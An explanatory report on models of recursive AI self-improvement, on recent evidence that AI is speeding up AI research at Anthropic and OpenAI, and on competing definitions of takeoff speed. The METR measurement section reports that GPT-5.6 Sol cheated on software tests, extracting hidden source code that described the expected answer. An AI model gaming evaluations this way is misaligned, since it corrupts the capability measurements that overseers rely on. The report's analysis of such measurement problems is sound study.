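Exponents of 0.9 and 1.1 lead to very different futures, but the first tenfold gain takes nearly the same time under both. Early progress is therefore weak evidence of which path AI is on, especially when measurements are rough.

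Mathematicians call the date when A becomes infinite a singularity. Ord isn't sure anyone in the field expects A to become infinite in reality. People who use these equations usually expect them to stop fitting before that date. A runaway equation can still be useful if it fits well while A grows by many factors of ten.

### Ideas that get harder to find

To work out r for AI research, economists start from a model of innovation that Charles Jones published in 1995:

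dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work it does with a given amount of computing. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, reflects how much researchers repeat each other's work and get in each other's way. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make only twice as much progress. The exponent β reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find.

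Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, δ × L^λ × A^(−β). If the number of researchers is fixed and β is above zero, this rate falls toward zero as A rises. Jones attributed steady growth to the rising number of researchers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research effort.

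For growth to stay constant, L^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, so each doubling of research labour supports λ/β doublings of efficiency. This ratio is called the returns to research. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, for example, the returns are 1.2.

Now suppose that AI does all the research. The amount of AI labour is the amount of computing, C, times the efficiency of the software, so L = C × A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

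dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If the amount of computing stays fixed, this reduces to the simple equation, with r equal to 1 + λ − β. Progress accelerates when λ exceeds β, or equivalently when returns to research exceed 1. Doubling the software's efficiency also doubles the AI workforce, without any extra hardware. Progress therefore speeds up if a doubled workforce can produce more than one further doubling of efficiency, and slows down if it produces less than one, because each round of progress then adds too little labour to keep up the pace in the next.

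Automating all of AI research is therefore not enough for an explosion. With returns of 0.8, AI could do all the research and still improve more and more slowly in percentage terms, though the switch from human to AI labour might give a large initial boost.

Writers use "r" for different things, so published values should be compared with care. Ord's r is the exponent 1 + λ − β. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who estimated the returns to software research in 2025, use r for λ/β. If λ is 0.4 and β is 0.2, Ord's r is 1.2 and theirs is 2. The two values always fall on the same side of 1, so either one shows whether progress accelerates, but they measure the strength of the acceleration differently. If Ord's r is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the last, whereas if Eth and Davidson's r is 2 and β is 0.2, each doubling takes only 13% less time than the last.

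### Thirty doublings

A billion-fold gain takes about 30 doublings. Under Jones's equation with AI labour and fixed computing, each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so each doubling takes a fixed percentage less or more time than the one before. The table assumes the first doubling takes a year.

| Each doubling takes | λ − β | Time for all 30 | Length of the 30th |
|---|---|---|---|
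| 10% more time than the last | −0.14 | 164 years | 16 years |
| The same time | 0 | 30 years | 1 year |
| 10% less time | 0.15 | 9.6 years | 17 days |
| 30% less time | 0.51 | 3.3 years | 17 minutes |

A fairly small difference between λ and β determines whether a billion-fold gain takes a decade or more than a century and a half. The gains also come late. When each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, efficiency grows only about a hundredfold in the first five years, then another ten-million-fold in the next four and a half.

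Software efficiency may not have room to double 30 times, which would be about a billionfold gain. Carlsmith estimates that 10¹⁵ operations a second are probably enough to match a human brain. If an AI started at that level, software a billion times as efficient would do the same work with a million operations a second, about what a personal computer managed in the mid-1980s. Such a machine seems very unlikely to be able to do everything a person can, however good its program. The first AI at human level might need far more than 10¹⁵ operations a second, which would leave more room for improvement, but software alone would probably still fall well short of a billionfold gain.

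Another problem with the last column of the table is that the equation sets no minimum time for developing a new model. It allows 17 minutes, but nobody can design, train and test a model that quickly today.

### Infinity needs ever shorter rounds

Jones's equation treats improvement as continuous, so each tiny gain immediately speeds up the next. In practice, an AI helps build a better system, which people or other AIs must train and test before it can contribute. Ord calls the length of one such round the generation time, and argues that it matters more to a runaway than the size of each round's gain.

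In the simple equation with r = 2, if A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year, A reaches infinity after exactly one year. If the improvement instead happens once a year, by adding A² to A, the level goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806, about 3.3 million and then about 11 trillion. It passes a billion in the sixth year but is always finite. The same is true of any rule with yearly rounds, because only a finite number of rounds fit before any date and each adds a finite amount.

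Ord proves that growth in rounds reaches infinity in finite time only if two conditions hold. The rounds must shorten so fast that infinitely many of them take a finite total time, and their gains must add up without limit. He calls the first condition the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who divided a journey into infinitely many steps.

Even if the time each round of improvement takes shrinks towards zero, the AI may not reach infinity in a finite time. If the rounds take a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, a billion of them take about 21 years, and the total grows without limit as more rounds are added. The AI therefore never finishes infinitely many rounds, even if each one multiplies its level by an enormous factor. But if the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is only slightly less, all the rounds together take about 101 years. The AI's level would then reach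 infinity within that time, even if it rose by only 1/n in the nth round. A mathematical singularity need not be sudden in human terms, since this one takes about a century.

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave a simple example in 1985. Computing speeds had been doubling about every two years. Suppose that AIs take over the research behind this trend and run on the computers they improve. The first doubling takes two years. The AIs then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. The doubling times add up to four years, at which point the model gives infinite computing speed.

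The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that speeds don't need to double each round for the total time to stay finite. If the nth generation of computers is n² times as fast as the first, and the first round takes two years, infinitely many rounds take about 3.3 years. The total time grows without limit if the nth generation is only n times as fast.

In Solomonoff's model, the 30th doubling would take about a tenth of a second. In that time the AIs would have to design a new kind of chip, manufacture it and move onto it. Ord notes that faster computers have also required growing amounts of labour and capital, and that physics limits how fast they can get. The model is useful because it makes the missing assumption easy to see.

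Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. A successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the method that prints the finest features on today's chips, takes decades to develop. Improving a model's main training takes months. An AI needs only seconds to rewrite its scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, but a fixed model that keeps doing this will probably soon run out of improvements.

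### A billion without infinity

A minimum time per round rules out infinite gains in a finite time, but it does much less to rule out a billion-fold gain. Suppose each round doubles efficiency and the first takes a year. The table gives the total time for 30 doublings, which is about a billion-fold gain, when no round can take less than one month or three months.

| Each round takes | No minimum | Minimum of one month | Minimum of three months |
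|---|---|---|---|
| The same time as the last | 30 years | 30 years | 30 years |
| 10% less time | 9.6 years | 9.7 years | 11.7 years |
| 30% less time | 3.3 years | 5.0 years | 9.0 years |

If later rounds more than double efficiency, the total time is even shorter. In the example that added A² every year, the sixth round contained more than 21 doublings, so the average doubling time was about 17 days, even though each round still took a year. So a falling doubling time is a sign that growth is accelerating, but not that it will reach infinity in a finite time.

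Growth can be faster than any exponential without ever reaching infinity, as it would in a singularity. The simple equation leaves out this kind of growth, because any r above 1 leads to infinity. Ord describes an AI whose level grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the monthly rate keeps rising like this, the level follows e^(0.05t²), with t in months. The level is finite at every date but grows a billion-fold in about 20 months.

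Kurzweil also expected this middle kind of growth. In an exchange with Moravec and the writer Vernor Vinge, he preferred an equation in which A improves in proportion to A × log(A). That makes A grow as a double exponential, an exponential whose exponent is also exponential. Ord finds this form plausible if A is the number of AI researchers and each becomes slightly more productive as the others share their findings. Kurzweil uses "Singularity" to mean a historical turning point. He doubted that there would be a mathematical singularity because he couldn't see how to get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world".

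Ord sketches how an intelligence explosion might go if each round multiplies an AI's level by a constant factor and rounds have a minimum length. At first people do the research and progress is exponential. As AIs take over more of the work, rounds get shorter and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once research runs entirely at machine speed, rounds stop getting shorter and growth is exponential again, at a much higher rate. Growth finally slows as the AI approaches some ceiling. If efficiency doubled once a year at the start and once a month at full machine speed, the fast exponential phase could raise it a billion-fold in two and a half years, provided the ceiling was high enough.

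The weakest assumption here is that every round brings the same proportional gain. If ideas get harder to find faster than AI labour grows, each round brings a smaller gain than the last, and growth slows even if the rounds stay short. Ord accepts that other patterns are possible.

He also warns that nobody can confirm or rule out a singularity from returns measured over a limited period. Whether A reaches infinity depends on its whole future path, and strong growth later can make up for weak growth now. Returns above 1 over some range are only limited evidence for acceleration. He suggests also tracking how returns change and how short the rounds can become, and thinks requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times may be good policy.

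Progress can be very fast even if it never accelerates on its own. Ord gives the example of AI that makes research ten times as fast and then keeps it at that speed, so the world gets a decade of AI progress every year. If efficiency would have doubled once a year with people alone, it would now double 30 times in three years, sooner than in any case in the two tables of doublings.

### The slowest part of the loop

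In Jones's equation with AI labour, λ and β stay constant however far efficiency rises. Cunningham and colleagues drop that assumption and split the loop into links. Better software makes AI more capable, and more capable AI does more research, which produces better software. The loop's strength is the product of its links' strengths, so one weak link can stop the acceleration even if the others are strong.

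Several shortages could weaken a link:

- People may still have to do some of the research, such as judging which ideas are worth pursuing.
- AI researchers need computing to run on.
- Larger models need computing for their final training.
- Better training may require data that nobody has collected. This shortage may matter less than it seems, since some researchers argue that most improvements in algorithms allow models to learn more from the same data.
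- Researchers need computing for experiments.

AI will also help with some parts of the research more than others. If half the cost of training a model goes to one process and half to another, and AI makes the second a billion times cheaper, the total cost falls by half and efficiency only doubles. Some parts also have little room for improvement. If a program uses a chip at 50% of its maximum speed, improving the program can at most double that. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls until AI learns to improve the part that holds it back.

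### Can thinking replace experiments?

Experiments are the most disputed of these bottlenecks. Researchers usually have to train models to find out whether an idea works. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. If AI labour grew a thousandfold while the number of chips stayed the same, most of the new AI researchers might have no chips to test their ideas on.

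How serious this is depends on whether labour can replace computing. If research needs the two in fixed proportions, as a bicycle needs one frame and two wheels, extra labour soon becomes useless. If one can easily replace the other, AIs could make up for scarce chips by choosing experiments more carefully, catching mistakes before a run starts and learning more from each result.

In a middle case, labour and experiments each have a weight of one half. Doubling both doubles the research effort, while doubling labour alone raises it by about 41%. If experiments stay fixed, the exponent on AI labour falls from λ to λ/2, so progress accelerates only if λ/β exceeds 2, rather than 1 as in the simple model.

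Better software might also reduce the computing each experiment needs. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can train twice as many models of a given quality. If models of that quality are good enough for testing new ideas, the supply of experiments grows along with AI labour, and the threshold in the middle case returns to 1. But some ideas work in small models and fail in large ones. If useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the leading models, each will keep using about as much computing as before, and better software won't increase the number that can be run.

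Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how far research labor can replace computing power. Their estimates range from the two being needed in fixed proportions to one easily replacing the other. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive and say it is unclear whether the need for experimental computing rises as training runs get larger.

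In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) argue that the debate rests on weak data and badly specified models. Cunningham and colleagues describe a possible direct test, in which a company would give its research teams random amounts of labour and computing and compare their progress. Because this would be expensive, they also suggest using AI labour in place of human labour, or asking managers how much faster their teams would go with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. A commenter on the forum version of Ho and Whitfill's essay doubted this approach and would rather study what stops AI from doing research tasks, such as its need for large amounts of data and its inability to keep learning on the job.

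Over a longer period, revenue from AI could also pay for more computing. Companies earn more from more capable systems and can spend the money on chips and data. This loop can accelerate progress even when software research alone can't, and Cunningham and colleagues say it is already at work inside AI companies. They expect the version in the wider economy to be slower. New chip factories and power stations take years to build.

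### Cheaper minds and better minds

The model in which AI labour equals computing power times efficiency describes an explosion in the amount of thinking, not its quality. Ord calls it an efficiency explosion or, more precisely, a labour explosion. It starts with an AI that can already do research as well as a person and then needs less and less computing power to run. He sees this as something like a lower bound, since such AIs could also work on becoming more intelligent whenever that was more useful. But the model doesn't describe how their intelligence would grow.

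In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the economist Karthik Tadepalli objects that Jones's model lets quantity replace quality without limit. The model implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. It also implies that enough copies of a weak AI could replace a much better one.

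Tadepalli instead treats research as a large set of different tasks. Efficiency is how much work AI does per unit of computing on the tasks it can perform, and capability is the share of tasks it can perform. Acceleration is self-sustaining if it continues with no growth in computing or human labour, which requires efficiency and capability to both improve fast enough.

Efficiency alone fails because people remain the bottleneck. Suppose AI can do 90% of the tasks, at no cost, and all the human researchers move to the remaining 10%. If every task is needed in fixed proportion, research can go at most ten times as fast, as under Amdahl's law. In general, if α is the share of tasks that AI can do, the highest possible speedup over human labour alone is:

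1 / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

Here σ measures how easily extra work on one task can make up for less work on another. It is zero when tasks must be done in fixed proportions. Tadepalli's central assumption is 0.61, which raises the limit for 90% automation from 10 to about 370. Uncertainty about σ therefore makes the limit very uncertain, but for any σ below 1 it is finite as long as people have to do some of the work.

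Gains in capability alone can't sustain runaway growth either. If AI learns to do more tasks but doesn't become more efficient, the same computers have to divide their work among more tasks. The total labour that people and AIs can supply for research stays fixed, and a fixed amount of labour can't keep growth going as ideas get harder to find.

Each requirement has its own returns to research, and each must exceed 1:

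Efficiency: λη/β

Capability: λμ/((1 − σ)β)

In Tadepalli's version, A stands for the general level of AI technology. A 1% rise in A makes AI η% more efficient and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ%. The formula for efficiency is the earlier λ/β with η added, because efficiency may grow faster or slower than the underlying technology. The smaller of the returns to efficiency and capability determines whether progress accelerates in the long run, so very fast gains in capability can't make up for slow gains in efficiency.

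This model also has important gaps. It includes the computing that runs AI researchers but not what their experiments need. The share of tasks that only people can do shrinks but never reaches zero, so the model can't describe fully automated research. An AI that chose research directions better than any person would count only as a more efficient worker on that task. Tadepalli acknowledges that this leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research judgement, which plays a large part in some forecasts.

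An AI could also complete an explosion in efficiency without surpassing people at everything. Software optimisations are unusually easy to check, because a computer can measure whether a program runs faster. Ord points out that much recent progress in AI has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can verify. On tasks without such a check, an AI's performance might level off even with unlimited effective compute.

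Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. The loop needs only the narrow kind, so AI could rapidly get better at improving AI software, and probably at much of mathematics and programming, while its ability to run a company or treat a patient improved much more slowly. They think narrow progress could eventually spill over into work that is harder to check, but their model doesn't determine how long that would take.

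## Is AI research already accelerating itself?

AI already speeds up AI research, but probably not yet by enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people and chips. Cunningham and colleagues reached that conclusion in September 2026 from a rough calculation. In November, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that most of the speed-up was probably due to AI. Both findings can be true, because AI companies have been adding staff and chips quickly, and the September calculation was about whether progress would keep accelerating if they stopped.

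### Fifteen per cent per point

Cunningham and colleagues assume that software efficiency and research effort have each tripled every year, which gives returns to research of 1. At that rate, effort has to keep tripling for efficiency to keep tripling. So far, more staff and more chips have supplied most of the growth in effort. For acceleration to sustain itself, AI alone would have to more than triple research effort each year.

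Tripling software efficiency would add about seven points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's single measure of a model's capabilities. Across past models, ten times more training compute went with about 15 more points, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms help as much as an equal gain in computing. AI could then supply the growth in research effort by itself if seven more points tripled that effort, an increase of about 15% per point, compounded continuously. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so to meet this threshold, switching to the newer model would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

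They estimate the real figure from a longer period. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, there was no firm evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model, and Anthropic's engineers have since estimated that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have taken a twelvefold gain over the same 16 points.

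The fourfold figure is the weakest input. It comes from a survey of engineers about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. It also describes only people's own tasks, and research needs more than human labour. If the true gain was twofold, the return was about 4% per point. But the return may have risen recently, which an average over 16 points wouldn't show. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight points, the return over that period was about 17% per point, already above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising, so their result doesn't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

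The threshold itself is hardly firmer. The table recalculates it with other growth rates from the studies they cite.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | Returns to research | Gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 3× | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3× | 3× | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3× | 2× | 1.6 | 10% |
| 10× | 3× | 2.1 | 7% |

The tenfold figure is an estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI and covers every stage of training. If he is right, 9% per point would already be enough. Research effort may also be growing faster than in any of these rows. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues leave this computing out because companies don't publish what they spend on it. Including it would lower the returns and raise the threshold.

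### How good are the returns?

Researchers have estimated the returns to research for several kinds of software, broadly by comparing how fast the software became more efficient with how fast the research behind it grew. Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* includes the results, among them the chess estimate from *Estimating Idea Production* and a computer vision estimate by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden.

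| Estimate | Kind of software | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | none given | 1–4 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Mostly the running of language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| *Estimating Idea Production* | Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

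Four of the six ranges include values both above and below 1, the threshold for acceleration. All the estimates also describe a period when people did nearly all the research, so they may not apply to research done by AI.

Small choices in the calculation can move an estimate from above 1 to below it. Tadepalli divides the logarithm of yearly efficiency growth (a factor of 2.5) by the logarithm of yearly staff growth (a factor of about 2.4) and gets 1.07. But researchers also had more chips for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows by a factor of about 3.3 a year. If staff and chips each count for half of research effort, and companies' supplies of chips grew at that rate, Tadepalli's figure falls to about 0.9.

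How much chips matter depends on whether labour can replace them. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate this from changes in the relative prices of labour and chips, but their results range from labour replacing chips easily to the two being needed in fixed proportions. If the proportions are fixed, even the highest returns in the table may not be enough without more chips.

In Tadepalli's model, the returns to capability have to exceed 1 as well. To estimate them, he assumes that an AI can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and none longer. He uses the lengths of 96 tasks from METR's tests to represent AI research. On those assumptions, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people, and the returns to capability are 3.45, far above 1.

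This is probably too optimistic. METR chose tasks that a person can finish alone and a computer can score, while much of research is deciding what to try. Task lengths are also a poor guide to a whole field. Across Tadepalli's range of task-length distributions, doubling the horizon could automate between 30% and 73% of the remaining work.

He ran the model 200,000 times with inputs drawn at random from their plausible ranges, and both kinds of return exceeded 1 in 49% of the runs. He warns that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on ranges he chose to cover the published evidence. The more useful result is that the most important missing data are on how fast efficiency grows, which could be anywhere from 1.5 to 7.5 times a year. None of the runs with the slowest fifth of values led to an explosion, while 85% of those with the fastest fifth did. Knowing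 this rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together.

### A test that ran out of hard tasks

METR's time horizons have grown exponentially for years, and the growth has recently sped up. In the METR figures that Tadepalli uses, the horizon of the leading models doubled every 196 days over 2019–2025 (3.6-fold growth a year) and every 131 days from 2023 on (6.9-fold a year). *METR Time Horizons* puts the pace after METR's update of early 2026 at tenfold a year, or a doubling every 110 days.

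A falling doubling time would indicate acceleration, but AI need not be the cause. Tadepalli relies on an estimate that better algorithms account for only 46% of the growth in horizons and more computing accounts for the rest. Companies could therefore have produced some of the acceleration by spending more on computing.

The latest estimates are also very imprecise. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a horizon of about three hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released six months later. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. Extending the trend since 2023 from GPT-5 gives about eight hours for Opus 4.6, which is well within that interval, so the apparent jump above the trend could be noise.

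To measure a model's horizon, METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it completes. Only five of the 228 tasks in its suite were 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. Claude Mythos Preview reached a horizon of "at least" 16 hours in the spring of 2026, and METR couldn't tell how far beyond that it might extend.

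Cheating then made the measurements even less reliable. In June METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports three estimates of the model's time horizon: 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as success. The interval around the 71-hour estimate ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of the three estimates robust, but it still judged that the model could not fully automate AI research.

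*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on 20 November, evaluates only publicly available models. Its new test suite includes much longer tasks and more that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Progress remained exponential on some of the work that a computer can check, but results were much weaker elsewhere. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

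Even there, the models had improved. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing tests, while those of a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Two ratings are too few to establish a trend, and Matt Putz of METR expects this to remain hard on such tasks. The results fit Cunningham and colleagues' suggestion that AI could improve quickly at work that is easy to check while its research judgement improves more slowly. They also give reason to distrust calculations like Tadepalli's that treat METR's older tasks as a sample of all AI research.

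### What the companies count

Tests of a model on its own can't show how much it helps the people who use it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argues that benchmarks may not reflect how far companies have automated their research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* makes a similar point and calls for direct evidence from inside AI companies. The companies have begun to publish such evidence, using several measures.

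Anthropic's most prominent figure is the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", which rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic divided the work into 378 categories, weighted them by the staff time they take, and rated each on a scale devised by Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no person involved. "Leads" is AL4, at which the AI can complete most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. AI at least collaborated (AL3 or above) on more than 90% of the work, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. None of the work was at AL5.

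The rise is steep, but it doesn't show how much faster research has become. Suppose AI did its 26% of the work instantly and without supervision, and had no effect on the other 74%. If research needs all the work in fixed proportions, it would go at most 1.35 times as fast. The true gain could be larger, because AI also helps with much of the remaining 74%, or smaller, because supervision takes time. Anthropic used its own models to help rate the work from Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method.

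In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code a day as they had up to 2024. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own view, tried to work out what this implies for research, which depends on how much researchers' other work limits coding. If they used to spend half their time coding, and every hour of other work needed a fixed amount of code, even instant coding would at most double their code output. An eightfold increase means that they now use far more code for each hour of other work. Some of the extra code may replace other work, for instance by running extra experiments, and some may be worth very little. The Decoder reports that human code review has become a new bottleneck at Anthropic.

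Anthropic has also compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time, compared with 50% for the Claude models released in 2025. This is some evidence of better judgement, since writing code faster wouldn't by itself help a model choose what to do next. On other tests, models outperform people who have 8 to 40 hours to optimise a program, but they usually fail at complex debugging. Cunningham and colleagues note that these results are hard to place on a common scale.

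Surveys measure speed more directly, but people are poor judges of their own speed. In a controlled experiment that METR published in 2025, AI tools slowed experienced programmers down, although the programmers thought the tools had made them faster. The tools have improved a great deal since then. A METR (2026) survey published in May asked technical workers how much AI had increased their speed and the value of what they produced, and the answers came to between 1.4 and 2 times. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff reported speedups of about six times with Claude Mythos 5 and about 12 times with the company's best internal model a few months later. Taken literally, that doubling would exceed the 15% threshold if the newer model scored less than 4.5 points higher, but the 2025 experiment is a good reason not to take it literally.

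A newer experiment of that kind, in which the same researchers work with and without AI, would be far better evidence than any of the surveys. The Decoder reports that METR has said such an experiment would be extremely informative but hard to organise.

OpenAI's evidence is thinner and mixed. The computing it devotes to internal coding has grown a hundredfold, which suggests that its staff find AI much more useful than before. But this growth measures how much they use AI, not how much research they get done, and internal coding's share of computing could still be small if it started very small. In November OpenAI reported that its models do worse on real tasks from employees than on the tasks in METR's original suite, which are easier to do and to check. According to Newsroom America, people disagree about how to interpret the gap.

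Outsiders can check very little of this. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, finds too little evidence to measure or forecast automated AI research. The evidence that exists depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Company claims are not always well supported when outsiders do review them. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little catastrophic risk by automating research, and found that the company had not adequately supported it, even with some unpublished material.

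### Two years of progress in one

METR's report of 5 November is the strongest evidence so far that AI is speeding up AI research. From 12 August to 29 October, Anthropic gave METR access to data on its training and computing and to the scores of unreleased models, and let it interview staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. It thinks the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times that earlier pace, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

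The main measurement is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If a point represents roughly the same amount of progress at the top of the index as lower down, it makes sense to compare speeds as a ratio, though a ratio of two scores would still be meaningless.

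METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI but stresses that this figure is very uncertain. If the pace doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have moved at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. Most of AI's contribution came from assisting people, and METR sees only some signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more. It treats the twelvefold figure from the Slack polls as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

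The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave an earlier estimate of 1.7 times. METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer models that only Anthropic can use. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could still suggest a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. That reading no longer fits when the internal models are included. Public scores could therefore miss an acceleration for months.

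The finding also exceeded some specialists' expectations. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not describe herself as part of the investigation, read the report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. METR (2026) had examined the same issue in September, before the release of Claude Opus 5.5, but had access to the model for only ten working days of testing.

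The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much the models have improved at everything else. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the years METR used for comparison, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is. But the estimate could be too low for the near future if AI takes over more of the research. METR saw no sign that a lack of algorithms, computing or data would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the investigation and isn't confident in that conclusion.

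Readers can't judge most of this themselves because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision, arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster. That is a reasonable concern, but removing the evidence leaves the public relying on METR's judgement. METR takes no payment for this work, although AI companies give it free access to their models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR's researchers also disagreed about some of the evidence.

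Even if the doubling is real and mostly due to AI, it doesn't show that the acceleration would sustain itself. A company can double its pace once, with AI as a better tool, and then stay at the new pace or slow down as ideas get harder to find. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but compute growing at its usual rate may still have contributed. To tell a one-time gain from a self-sustaining one, METR would need to know how much each new model adds to research when staff and chips stay the same. The 1.9-fold figure compares only two periods, so it can't show whether the pace was still rising by October.

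## How long do experts expect takeoff to last, and why do they disagree?

Experts estimate that if AI research begins to accelerate itself, going from human-level AI to superintelligence could take anywhere from days to decades. Their estimates differ partly because they disagree about how research works and partly because they measure takeoff between different starting and ending events.

### Nine months can be fast, moderate or slow

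Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gives the classic definitions of takeoff speed, measured from when an AI reaches the general human level. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries.

Other writers define fast and slow takeoff differently. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) counts anything up to a couple of weeks as fast and months to years as slow. He quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2008 described self-improvement that reaches superintelligence in "weeks or less" after a critical point. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the widely read scenario AI 2027, treats a takeoff of under a year as fast in its *AI Futures Model* (2025). A nine-month takeoff would be fast for the AI Futures Project, moderate for Bostrom and slow for Luuk.

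Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, measures takeoff speed by economic growth. His 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* defines a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. World output now grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would transform the economy at an unprecedented pace. He also wrote that an intelligence explosion seemed very likely to him. He disagreed with Yudkowsky mainly about how much the world would already have changed by then because of weaker AI.

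Christiano's and Bostrom's measures of takeoff speed can give opposite results. Suppose ordinary AI doubles world output between 2031 and 2035, and one company then goes from human-level AI to superintelligence in three days. Christiano would call this takeoff slow because output first doubled over four years, while Bostrom would call it fast because superintelligence came within days of human-level AI. Now suppose it takes twenty years to get from human-level AI to superintelligence, while laws keep AI out of most industries. When the laws change, output doubles within a year. Bostrom would call this takeoff slow, and Christiano would call it fast.

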